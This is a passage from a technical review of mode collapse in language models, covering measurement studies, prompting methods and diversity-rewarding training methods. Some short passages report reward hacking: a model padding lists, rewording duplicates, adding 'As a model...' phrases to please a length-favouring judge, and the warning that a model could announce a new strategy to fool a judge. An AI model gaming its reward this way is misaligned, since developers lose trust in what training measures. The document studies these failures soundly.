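The last three rows are fairly close, considering how different the measures are. Imitation and preference training account for most of the narrowing, while checkable rewards account for little of it. But all four rows come from one family of open models, and a company that uses other data or trains longer on rewards could get a different split.

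Some of a model's favourite answers are present before post-training. Vo and colleagues asked each question both directly and through 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Olmo 3 chose the monarch every time when asked directly and in 93% of the scenarios. When it had to pick a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of direct requests but only 13% of the scenarios. Vo and colleagues call a preference deep if it persists across the scenarios and shallow if it doesn't. Deep preferences appeared on 9.8% of prompts before post-training and 12.6% after, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

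Newer commercial models have more favourites. Claude Sonnet 5 had a favourite on 77.7% of the prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54.5%, and most of these were also shallow. The scenarios may exaggerate the difference between deep and shallow favourites, because a number that suits a raffle ticket may not suit a classroom exercise.

### Describing a distribution without drawing from it

A model that always gives the same answer may still have information about the alternatives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When the percentages were reversed, the answer switched to B, so the model was using the percentages, but only to choose the more likely option.

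Eight prompts for drawing one answer at a time all failed on five such tasks, putting at least 43% of the probability in the wrong place on average. When the model instead described the whole distribution in one call, the error was 3%.

The same pattern appeared with real opinions. The usual method has the model imitate a series of invented respondents and adds up their answers. On 100 survey questions, this misplaced 46% of the probability. Asking the model directly how the public would answer reduced this to 22%.

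The study also tested whether instruction training causes the problem or merely accompanies it. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the experimenters varied the size of that change. For Qwen2.5, the error was about 20% with none of the change, 46% with all of it, and 52% when the change was a quarter larger. Further training on code, without instructions, didn't increase the error. This is good evidence that instruction training damages the ability to draw at random, at least in small open models. But even before that training, the models were unreliable when there were five options.

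### Why a higher temperature isn't enough

A higher temperature should produce more of the alternatives if the model still gives them some probability, but the maximum setting can be too low. For some of the requested distributions, the leading option was so far ahead that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the maximum was 2.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 14 models. In one of its examples, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. The paper found that models put too much probability on a few good tokens and spread the rest over a long tail that mixes good and bad tokens.

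For example, a language model asked for a bakery name might give one name a probability of 90%, nine other good names 1% each, and 10,000 nonsense tokens a combined 1%.

| Temperature | Leading name | Nine other good names | Nonsense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.25 | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

The other good names gain at first, then lose out because there are so many nonsense tokens.

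A cut-off would solve this invented case, since all ten good names rank above the nonsense. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether real rankings separate good tokens from bad ones this cleanly. They took possible next tokens from throughout a model's ranking, let the model complete the text after each one, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Good tokens often ranked below bad ones, so any cut-off either excluded good options or admitted bad ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

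These losses multiply over a long answer. If a cut-off keeps 80% of the good continuations at each step, about 11% remain reachable after ten steps and about 1% after twenty. Jiang and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested min-p, a cut-off that adapts to the model's confidence at each step. Even at a temperature of 2, 61% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

### What each explanation predicts

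The accounts of mode collapse differ mainly in what they expect to happen when a developer changes one part of training.

| Suspected cause | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Narrow examples | Examples from more sources preserve more variety, even with the same training method |
| The reward formula | Equally rewarded answers keep their old ratio, while small reward gaps under a weak penalty leave one winner |
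| Larger pushes for common answers | Longer reward training narrows the answers further, even among equally good ones |
| The form of the penalty | Replacing the usual KL penalty restores variety |
| Preferences from before post-training | Some favourites survive rewording and resist later training |

Narrow training examples are the best-supported explanation for the early losses of variety, since Think and Instruct used the same methods but lost variety at different stages. The reward formula is a mathematical result, but how closely real training approaches its optimum is an open question. The models that went straight to checkable rewards suggest that training can stop far short of it. Those models are only weak evidence against the explanation that common answers get larger pushes, because such pushes would also take time to have their full effect.

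Some preferences may predate post-training, and this explanation is compatible with any of the others. When Vo and colleagues gave Olmo 3 further training for variety, shallow preferences fell by 10.3 percentage points and deep ones by only 4.5. Deep preferences were rarer to begin with, so the difference is smaller than these figures suggest. The reward formula would explain why such preferences last. If naming the monarch and naming a rarer butterfly receive the same reward, the monarch remains more common by whatever margin it had when reward training began.

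## Getting different items without retraining

If a model still names the monarch most often after post-training when asked for a butterfly, a user who wants rarer ones has to get them from the model as it is. Five methods can help. The table shows roughly how many calls each takes to produce twenty bakery names, and how each tends to fail.

| Method | Calls for twenty names | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
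| Raise the temperature | 20 | The text becomes incoherent before it becomes varied enough |
| Ask for all the names in one answer | 1 | Items get shorter and worse |
| Ask again with earlier answers in view | 2 to 20 | The model overlooks items on a long list |
| Split the subject into parts and fill each | 2 or more | The parts may not match what she wants |
| Generate too many and remove duplicates | 25 to 200 | The cost climbs as new ideas run out |

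A sensible procedure is to ask for one list, remove the duplicates, ask for replacements, and split the subject into narrower ones if the replacements repeat earlier items.

Most prompts that researchers use with these methods state the requirement that the owner left unsaid, for example by asking for "distinct" options or a "diverse" response. If a model then gives different items, that shows it can produce them, but not that it would have inferred the need for variety. Some prompts are exceptions, such as "Tell 5 jokes about coffee", which states only a kind of item and a number.

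### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature needs no extra calls, but it adds little variety. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 990 ideas from people with 990 from GPT-4o. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of different ideas from 89 to 97 by the finer of two counts, compared with 209 for people. At temperature 2, the output was often too garbled to sort.

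In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS 120B write stories at both temperature settings. The variety among acceptable stories hardly changed, but the share that passed a quality check fell from 74.5% to 52.1%. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, have a fixed temperature when they reason before answering.

### Asking for all the items, then for more

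In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 18 open models. The models averaged 13.7 different answers with one answer per call, 18.3 with two per call, and 27.8 when the prompt asked for every answer the model could think of. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and on a second set of prompts the answers were about two-thirds shorter. A combined score for variety and quality still nearly doubled.

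The owner should say how many names she wants. When Liu and colleagues asked five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for every answer they could give, the models averaged only seven to nine answers per call.

Asking for a list works poorly when the items are long. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several stories in one answer, only 19% passed Geng and colleagues' quality check, compared with 79.5% of stories written in separate calls.

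If the list falls short, the owner can ask for more in the same conversation, which gives far more variety than separate calls, as the NoveltyBench results showed. However, the model has to process the earlier answers again each time. Over twenty turns with one item each, it reprocesses 190 items, counting repeats. This hardly matters for names, but for 500-token stories it adds 95,000 tokens. The calls also can't run at the same time, because each depends on the one before.

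### Why typical text wins

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed a more elaborate list prompt, based on a theory of why models collapse. They argue that people who rate answers favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. If so, the reward for an answer has two parts:

*r*(*y*) = true merit(*y*) + α log π_ref(*y*)

Here π_ref is the model before reward training, and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the reward optimum, with β as the strength of the penalty, gives

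π*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true merit(*y*) / β)

Reward training therefore raises the starting probabilities to a power above one. Suppose two names have equal merit, their starting probabilities are 60% and 40%, and the power is 4. The fourth powers are 0.1296 and 0.0256, so after rescaling, the more typical name has a probability of about 84% and the other about 16%. Sampling at temperature 0.25 would have the same effect on these two names.

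To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to rate as more helpful the answer to which a base model (one without post-training) assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

These figures are hard to apply. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of the preference may reflect real merit. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Dividing 0.57 by the number of tokens gives a weight of about 0.14 for a four-token name and about 0.003 for a 200-token story. If β is 0.05, the powers are about 3.9 and 1.06, so the bias could be strong for bakery names and almost negligible for stories.

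It also cannot explain all the lost variety. In the same paper's tests on Tülu 3, an open family of models, the diversity score for poems fell from 45.4 to 20.8 during imitation training, then to 10.8 during preference training.

### One joke, five jokes, or five jokes with probabilities

Suppose that a model has collapsed completely and always gives its most typical response. The three requests should then have different results.

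- "Tell me a joke about coffee" gets the most typical joke every time.
- "Tell me five jokes about coffee" gets the most typical list of five. Lists in the training text seldom repeat an item, so the five jokes differ, but another call returns the same five.
- "Tell me five jokes about coffee with their probabilities" gets the most typical weighted list, which should reflect how common each joke was in the training text.

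The third request is Verbalized Sampling. Typically, the user asks for five responses drawn at random from the full distribution, each with a numerical probability. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10. Lowering that threshold increased variety.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues collected 30 answers to each of 100 prompts for poems, stories and jokes. The two list methods produced five answers per call. The first three rows of the table show an embedding-based score from 0 to 100, averaged over several models. The other rows show how much people rated the answers in a pair as differing, on a scale from 1 to 4.

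| | One per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems, embedding score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embedding score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embedding score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized Sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as separate calls on the embedding measure of diversity. For jokes, about nine-tenths of the gain came from simply asking for a list, whether diversity was measured with embeddings or rated by people. For stories, people saw almost no benefit from a plain list, so most of the gain came from also asking for probabilities. Bakery names are probably more like jokes than stories.

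Verbalized Sampling also did only slightly better than plain lists on 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state. Over 100 answers, separate calls covered 10% of the correct answers, plain lists 64% and Verbalized Sampling 67%. About 96% of the answers were correct with either kind of list. Verbalized Sampling helped more with training data. Small models trained on 1,000 maths problems written by larger models averaged 36.1% on maths tests when the problems came from Verbalized Sampling, 34.3% when they came from plain lists and 30.6% when they came from separate calls.

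The probabilities can be informative. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for US states, the averages over ten trials closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. But models are often overconfident when they state their confidence as a number. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work in which most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The owner can ask for probabilities to encourage variety without relying on the numbers.

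Later comparisons were less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. Geng and colleagues found that plain lists usually beat it on short tasks, perhaps because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 answers per prompt. For *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026) collected 20 answers from GPT-5-mini to each NoveltyBench prompt. Separate calls gave an average of 15.25 different answers, compared with 9.76 for Verbalized Sampling. But a language model judge rated the Verbalized Sampling answers as slightly more different from each other, so the result depends on the measure.

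### Adding randomness

Another approach is to have the model choose at random. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) introduced a method of the same name, in which the model writes a random string and uses it to choose an answer. For example, the model might write "k7Q", add up the standard character codes (107 + 55 + 81 = 243), divide by 20 and use the remainder, 3, to pick from twenty options.

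Having the model base its answer on a random string works well for requests that call for independent draws. With this method, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for heads 30% of the time and came about as close to the target as an ordinary random number generator. On NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts, the method raised the average number of different answers among eight responses from 4.70 to 6.19, while a higher temperature raised it to 5.57. On prompts from real conversations, the method raised the average from 3.39 to 5.25. The model usually listed some answers and used the string to pick one. For creative tasks, it more often made a template and used parts of the string to fill the gaps.

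Zhang, Xin and Zhong got the opposite result with GPT-5-mini, which gave only 4.74 different answers in twenty. They also estimated that about 0.3% of the variation in the strings reached Qwen3-4B's answers, compared with 55% for varied outlines. That test puts the strings at a slight disadvantage. Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about eight billion parameters may fail to carry out the method, and Qwen3-4B has four billion. The estimate is also an average per token, so a single choice at the start of a long answer would barely affect it. Neither point explains the GPT-5-mini result.

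Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put a random word or sentence before the request. They ran 100 prompts such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors" 100 times each, which gave 1,000 items per prompt. The table shows the median number of different items.

| Model | Plain prompt | With a random word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 |
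| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 |

Agrawal and Goyal call the gains relatively small. With the plain prompt, Claude's first list had ten items, and the next 99 lists typically added only six more. An appendix reports that meaningless strings worked exactly as well as words for Gemma, so the meaning of the word doesn't matter unless that result is a copying error.

More variety isn't always better. A second set of prompts asked for ranked items, such as the ten largest African countries by area, and Gemma's median rose from 22 to 32. A question like that has one correct list, so extra answers are mistakes. The experiment didn't measure accuracy.

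Even perfectly random sampling produces repeats. Twenty independent draws from a list of twenty names include only about thirteen different names on average. Repeats are right for die rolls, but someone who wants twenty different names would do better to take the whole list.

### Splitting the subject into parts

The owner could ask for four names based on ingredients, four on places, four on times of day, four on family history and four puns. This forces the model beyond the names it produces most often, because a name like Daily Bread fits only some of the categories. The model can propose the categories itself, but this takes another call.

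Zhang, Xin and Zhong tested two versions. In one, the model writes a set of varied outlines in a single call, then writes one answer per outline. In the other, it lists features such as tone and perspective, with several values for each, and a program picks combinations that differ as much as possible. GPT-5-mini gave 16.75 different answers in twenty with outlines and 16.46 with combinations, only slightly more than the 15.25 from separate calls. Outlines helped Qwen3-4B more, raising its count from 10.96 to 13.85.

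Gacha Decoding, named after vending machines that dispense random toys, makes the choices one at a time. For a chat request, the model first names four decisions that will shape the answer. For each decision in turn, it lists at least 24 options, and a random number generator picks one. The options for later decisions depend on the earlier picks, so a story set in ancient Rome might lead to a choice between gladiators and senators. Finally, the model lists eight complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the answer. This process allows at least 24⁴ × 8, or about 2.7 million, sequences of choices, but each answer takes seven model calls.

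The table compares methods on Claude Opus 4.8, with 256 answers per prompt. Each score is the effective number of different answers among those that passed a quality check, with similar answers counted as partly the same. The story score averages eight features, such as setting and tone, so the two score columns aren't comparable.

| Method | Chat requests | Stories | Stories that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
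| Separate calls | 1.84 | 5.53 | 79.5% |
| Random string in the prompt | 2.89 | 6.14 | 97.0% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4.10 | 6.91 | 46.8% |
| Random persona for the model | 5.54 | 8.37 | 83.8% |
| Plain lists | 7.87 | 5.65 | 19.0% |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 11.84 | 97.8% |

With 128 answers per prompt, Gacha Decoding scored 10.61 on chat requests using an outside source of randomness, but only 5.34 when Claude chose from its own options, because Claude favoured those near the middle of the list. The method lost some quality, as a judge accepted 80% of its chat answers, compared with 95% of those from separate calls.

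Gacha Decoding would take about 140 calls to produce twenty names, which is hard to justify when one call can return a list. The method makes more sense for stories or large datasets. Splitting can also add variety that nobody asked for. If the owner mainly wants puns, taking an equal number of names from each part would give her only four puns.

### Generating too many and removing the duplicates

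A program can check the results of any of these methods and discard repeats. If a fraction *d* of new items are duplicates, each item the program keeps takes 1 / (1 − *d*) attempts on average, the same formula as for rejecting items that the user already knows. Getting twenty names at one name per call takes an average of 25 calls when *d* is 0.2 and 200 when it is 0.9. About one in 20 research ideas survived Si and colleagues' filter.

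In practice *d* rises during the run, because each name the program keeps gives later attempts one more name to repeat. The next table shows the average number of calls needed to collect twenty different names, assuming the model draws from a fixed pool of equally likely names.

| Names in the pool | Calls for all twenty | Calls for the twentieth alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 22 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 27 | 1.9 |
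| 25 | 38 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 72 | 20 |

Real models favour some names over others, so the true costs are higher, and a filter that wrongly rejects good names raises them further.

### When to stop and return a shorter list

The results so far can show whether another attempt is worthwhile. Seven ideas appeared exactly once in the owner's original twenty lines. If each line came from a separate call, a standard estimate of the chance that the next call gives something new is the number of ideas seen once divided by the number of calls, here 7 / 20, or 35%. The next new name should therefore take about three calls, which makes another attempt worthwhile. A run of repeats is weaker evidence than it looks that new names have run out. Ten repeats in a row would happen about 6% of the time if one call in four still gave a new name, and about 35% of the time if one in ten did.

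Repeating the same request also tends to miss the same items. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, had four models list parts such as sensors from technical documents, then merged the lists from separate calls. One call found 65.6% of the parts, and four calls together found 92.1%. If each call had an independent 65.6% chance of finding each part, four would have found 98.6%. Splitting the subject or rewording the request is therefore worth trying before concluding that no ideas are left.

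If changing the request still produces mostly repeats, the system should stop once finding another item takes more effort than the item is worth to the asker. The owner might accept ten more calls for a name, but probably not a hundred. If someone asks for 100 constellations, the system should list all 88 and explain why there are no more. Similarly, the owner is better off with eleven names and a note that further attempts only repeated them than with twenty lines she has to sort herself.

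## Training a model to give different items

Asking again, splitting the subject and deleting duplicates don't change the model, so the owner has to repeat the work for every list. A developer can instead train the model to give different items. Ordinary reward training tends to make the items more alike, because it scores each answer alone. To fix this, researchers have tried many ways of scoring several answers together, but most of them still let the model earn the reward without useful variety.

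### Closing the duplicate loophole

Suppose a model must give three answers to a question that can have several correct ones. It has three candidates, which are correct with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. If every correct answer earns a point, three copies of the safest candidate earn 2.7 points on average, while giving all three candidates earns 1.6, so training will favour the copies. The table compares this rule with two others, assuming that a program compares the answers only as strings.

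| Scoring rule | Best candidate three times | Best candidate in three wordings | All three candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One point per correct line | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| One point per distinct correct answer | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| No points if any two lines match | 0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Either change to the rule makes exact copies a bad choice, but rewording brings the loophole back unless the program can recognize reworded copies.

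Scoring a list zero for containing any duplicate is harsh when the list is long. In a list of twenty names, if each name after the first has a 5% chance of repeating an earlier one, about 62% of lists will contain a repeat and score zero. A list with nineteen distinct names and one repeat would score the same as a list that gives one name twenty times. Counting distinct names instead would give the first list 19 out of 20.

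None of these rules teaches a model when to stop. A line with a 1% chance of being correct adds 0.01 points on average and carries no penalty, so padding the list always raises the score a little. A developer could subtract points for each line. With a penalty of 0.35 points per line, the two best candidates score 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.60, and adding the third lowers the total to 0.55. The right penalty depends on how much a useless line bothers the asker.

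### Three answers in one reply

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B to reason once and then give several answers, usually three. Their method, Multi-Answer RL, gives a point for each answer on a list of correct ones. The reply scores zero if two answers match after a program standardizes their text. The prompt asks for exactly three "DISTINCT" answers, so the model doesn't have to infer that they should differ.

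One test used descriptions of patients' symptoms, each with several plausible diagnoses. The table shows the share of the three answers that were different, the share that were correct, and the accuracy of a single answer. The single answer is either the first in a list or a random one of three separate replies.

| Model's reward training | How it gave three answers | Different | Correct | Single answer |
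| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer at a time | Separate calls | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| None | One reply | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| One answer at a time | One reply | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Three answers together | One reply | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

Comparing the top and bottom rows makes it look as though the new training raised distinctness from 0.62 to 1.00. But the model trained on single answers already reached 0.99 when the prompt asked it for three. Nearly all the gain in distinctness came from the request, and the training mainly made the answers more accurate. The fall in single-answer accuracy from 0.50 to 0.42 also appeared without the new training, so asking for three answers is the likelier cause. (The two accuracy columns probably use different standards. A random one of three replies should be correct as often as the three are on average, which is 0.62 rather than 0.50.)

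On programming tasks, by contrast, asking for three programs in one reply wasn't enough to get three different ones. The model trained on single answers averaged 1.93 different programs this way, compared with 2.09 in three separate calls. Multi-Answer RL raised the one-reply average to 2.98, and the average number of correct programs from about 1 to 1.35.

The count of programs, however, includes small variations, because Puri and colleagues treat two programs as different if their syntax trees, the structures a computer derives from the code, differ. In their example, three programs check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of them turn the numbers into text and compare the lengths, one with a couple of extra steps, and the third repeatedly divides by ten. The three programs therefore contain only two ideas, like a list with Golden Crust, The Golden Crust and Proof.

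In a variant of the method, the model also gives a probability for each answer and loses points for the squared error of each probability. This doesn't prevent padding, but it lets the model give a weak third answer a low probability. On the medical test, the typical gap between stated confidence in the whole set and actual success fell from 13 percentage points to 2.

### Rewarding different strengths

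Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues point out that Multi-Answer RL discourages direct duplicates without rewarding answers for specializing. Their alternative, Vector Policy Optimization, works where a task has several separate scores, such as one for each test that a program should pass. The model again writes several answers in one reply. The training program then draws many random weightings of the scores, finds the best answer under each, and averages the results:

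reward(*S*) = average over weightings *w* of the highest value of *w* · *r*(*y*) among answers *y* in *S*

Here *r*(*y*) is the list of scores for answer *y*, and *w* · *r*(*y*) is their weighted sum. Suppose a judge scores bakery names for charm and for clarity. All You Knead gets 1 for charm and 0 for clarity, The Corner Oven gets 0 for charm and 1 for clarity, and Butter Lane gets 0.6 for both. The weight on charm can be anything from 0 to 1, and the weight on clarity is 1 minus that.

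| Pair of names | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Butter Lane twice | 0.60 |
| Butter Lane and All You Knead | 0.68 |
| All You Knead and The Corner Oven | 0.75 |

With equal fixed weights, Butter Lane would score 0.6 and the others 0.5, so ordinary training would lead the model to choose Butter Lane. Random weightings favour the pair with opposite strengths.

The reward depends only on the answers' scores. Adding Crumb to a list that includes Butter Lane would not raise the reward if both names scored 0.6 for both qualities, even though Crumb is a different idea. Two versions of one name can earn a higher reward than either alone if the longer one is clearer and the shorter one more charming. A model could exploit this by changing only the features that affect the judge's scores.

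Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested the method on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from two to four paragraphs. The model gets a separate score for each paragraph it cites and for its final answer. The table shows the score of the best answer among 3 or 30, and how much the answers' scores differ.

| Training | Best of 3 | Best of 30 | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward for one answer | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.054 |
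| Reward for the best of several attempts | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.175 |
| Multi-Answer RL | 0.599 | 0.633 | 0.814 |
| Vector Policy Optimization | 0.742 | 0.832 | 0.587 |

Multi-Answer RL produced the most varied answers but also the worst, so variety alone isn't worth much. Vector Policy Optimization did best with 30 answers but not with three. On a maze task, it also scored highest among the trained models at 30 answers, with 0.593, but the same model scored 0.714 before this training. Training improved the model's typical answer but removed some routes it would otherwise have found in 30 tries.

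The method helps little when the scores rise and fall together. On UltraFeedback, a set of general chat requests with five quality scores, it did no better than ordinary training on the best answer found. Bakery names may have the same problem, because a judge who likes a name will probably rate it highly on every score.

### Making separate answers differ

Other methods reward separate attempts at the same request rather than a single list. The model can then vary its answers only by spreading its probability more widely across possible answers, which also changes what people get when they ask for one thing.

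In *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a small model predict the diagnoses a hospital patient would receive at the next visit. The model made 16 attempts per patient and named one diagnosis in each. If *c* attempts named the same correct diagnosis, each scored 1/*c* of a point. Ten attempts that all name one correct diagnosis therefore score one point between them, and the group's total equals the number of distinct correct diagnoses named.

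The next table shows the share of a patient's actual diagnoses that appeared among the model's top 30 predictions.

| Reward training | Share found |
| --- | --- |
| None | 39.5% |
| A full point for every correct attempt | 34.7% |
| A point shared among repeats | 40.3% |
| A shared point, plus training on the full set of correct diagnoses | 46.0% |

Rewarding every correct attempt in full made the model worse than it was before reward training. By step 100, its 16 attempts covered only 1.5 different correct diagnoses on average, compared with 2.9 when repeated answers split a single point. Splitting the point did little more than prevent this decline. Most of the improvement came from also training the model on correct answers that its own attempts might have missed, since rewards can't reinforce an answer the model never gives.

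The model can't increase this reward by repeating a diagnosis, because exact copies share one point. Two diagnosis codes for nearly the same illness could still earn a point each. The number of different wrong diagnoses per group also rose, from about 1.5 to 4.1. A wrong guess earns nothing, but the tenth copy of a correct diagnosis earns only a tenth of a point, so the model gives up less reward by guessing something else.

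Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, used a broader framework called set reinforcement learning, in which the members of a set share its score. The model makes several attempts at a maths problem, and a judge model groups them by strategy. A program then forms sets of *n* attempts and scores each one:

score = average reward × (number of different strategies / *n*)

An attempt's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average for all sets. If the credit is positive, training makes that attempt more likely.

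This scoring can favour wrong answers. Suppose a model makes four attempts, of which three succeed with the same strategy and one fails with a different strategy. With sets of three, the set of successes scores 1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.333, and each of the other three sets scores 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.444. The average is about 0.417. The failed attempt appears only in the higher-scoring sets, so its credit is about +0.028, while each successful attempt gets about −0.009. Training would make the failed attempt more likely and the successful ones slightly less likely. If the successful attempts instead split one point between them, the failed attempt would get no reward and become less likely.

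Orney and colleagues intend training to promote a poor answer if it differs from the others, because a new strategy may fail at first and succeed with practice. This makes sense for hard maths problems, but for bakery names, it could promote a poor name merely because the other names are alike.

On maths tests, the method raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts by up to 20%. Models given ordinary reward training did worse than the untrained model once each had about 32 attempts. The maths scores are more convincing than the rise in the number of strategies, because the judge model that rewarded variety during training also counted the strategies.

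Two artificial tasks show how much the number of strategies depends on what counts as a different strategy. In one, the model has to find a point on a curve such as *y* = *x*² + 3*x* + 7. Each point counts as a separate strategy, so (1, 11) and (2, 17) count as two, although the model could find both by substituting a number for *x*. The method found more than five times as many successful strategies as ordinary training on these tasks, but some of the increase may come from applying the same procedure to more numbers.

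Orney and colleagues warn that a model may learn to exploit the judge. It could, for example, announce a new approach in its first sentence and then solve the problem in the usual way.

### Preferring the rarer answer

For preference training, developers often pair the highest-scoring of several answers with the lowest-scoring. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the training method but changes how the pairs are chosen. It uses the rarest of the answers scoring near the top as the better one and the most common of those near the bottom as the worse one.

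Suppose the high-scoring bakery names are Daily Bread three times and Second Breakfast once, and the low-scoring ones are Bread Shop three times and Loaf Zone once. The program would teach the model to prefer Second Breakfast to Bread Shop. Daily Bread wouldn't be in that pair, so the model wouldn't directly learn to avoid it.

The result is different when all acceptable answers have the same score. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. More than 10% were called Astrid. Every answer in the right format scored 1, so the program chose both the preferred and the rejected answer from the same set, and it could reject an answer just because the person's name was common. This training increased the number of different names, cities and jobs by up to 30% on average compared with the original model, and by up to 45.6% compared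 with ordinary preference training.

That is a sensible way to get random people, but a format check doesn't show whether a city exists. The program measured rarity by how often a word appeared or how probable the answer was. An invented city or a misspelled name would rank above a real one on either measure. The method can instead use a judge model to pick the most and least varied answers, which avoids this weakness but introduces the judge's own errors.

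### Setting a bar for quality

A model can easily vary its answers by giving bad ones, so *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines a reward for variety with a minimum standard of quality. Its method, MoDA, gives the model a numbered role in the prompt, such as "You are role 3", and six roles answer the same request. Each answer is rewarded for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five, so one unusual answer can't raise the variety reward for five similar ones.

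An answer gets this credit only if a judge model scores it above a threshold. The threshold for each request starts from the lowest score among five answers by the original model and rises with the gap between their average and highest scores. Separate penalties apply to answers that are too long, use the wrong language or contain stray role labels.

The penalties address problems that arose in training. Without the language penalty, some models mixed languages, which increased the distance between answers but reduced their quality. A version of the model GLM-4-9B added phrases such as "As a model..." because the judge favoured long answers. Deleting those phrases raised its quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30. A version trained only for variety stopped giving useful answers when it used the roles.

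Out of 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades before training and 40 after. Putting roles in the prompt wasn't enough without the training. But when the model reasoned before answering, the average distance between answers to one request rose from 0.14 to 0.91, compared with the distance of about 0.89 that Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers to unrelated requests. The comparison is rough because embedding models differ, but answers to the same request probably shouldn't be that far apart. On NoveltyBench, where the distance reached 0.80, average quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 despite the bar.

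One published example is a request for "one well received book that often appears in top book lists". The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Some of this variety seems shallow, since the titles are so alike. More importantly, *To Kill a Mockingbird* is on many lists, so it is a good answer however often people ask. A recent thriller like *The Night Fire* fits the request less well.

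Some questions need only one answer, and *Forty Shades of Blue* gives Einstein's birthday as an example. MoDA lets the developer turn variety off by leaving out the role, and the model then answers in its ordinary way. The person or program that calls the model therefore has to decide whether the request calls for variety.

### Protecting the variety that was already there

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) try to preserve the variety the model had before post-training, rather than reward variety. During the model's original training on text, a short description comes before each document, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" or "ACTION: departure". The model learns to write the description first and then the text.

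Post-training then teaches the model to write a good answer for a given description, but ignores errors in the description itself. The model is therefore not directly trained towards the narrower range of topics in the post-training examples. When someone later asks for a bakery name, the model might first write a description that mentions early mornings or family history, then a name to match.

On a story-writing test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary instruction-trained models and models without post-training. With the usual form of instruction training, larger models lost more variety, apparently because they matched the narrow examples more closely.

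This method has no variety reward for the model to exploit. But the model keeps any favourites it had before post-training, and two separate calls can still draw the same description. The method also has to be in place from the start, so a developer can't apply it to a finished model.

### Teaching a model when to vary

Most of these experiments train a model to produce variety but not to infer that someone wants it. Puri and colleagues ask for variety in the prompt, MoDA needs a switch, and methods that reward separate attempts often start from requests for a single thing. If developers rewarded variety on every request, the model would produce too much of it when asked for things like labels or die rolls.

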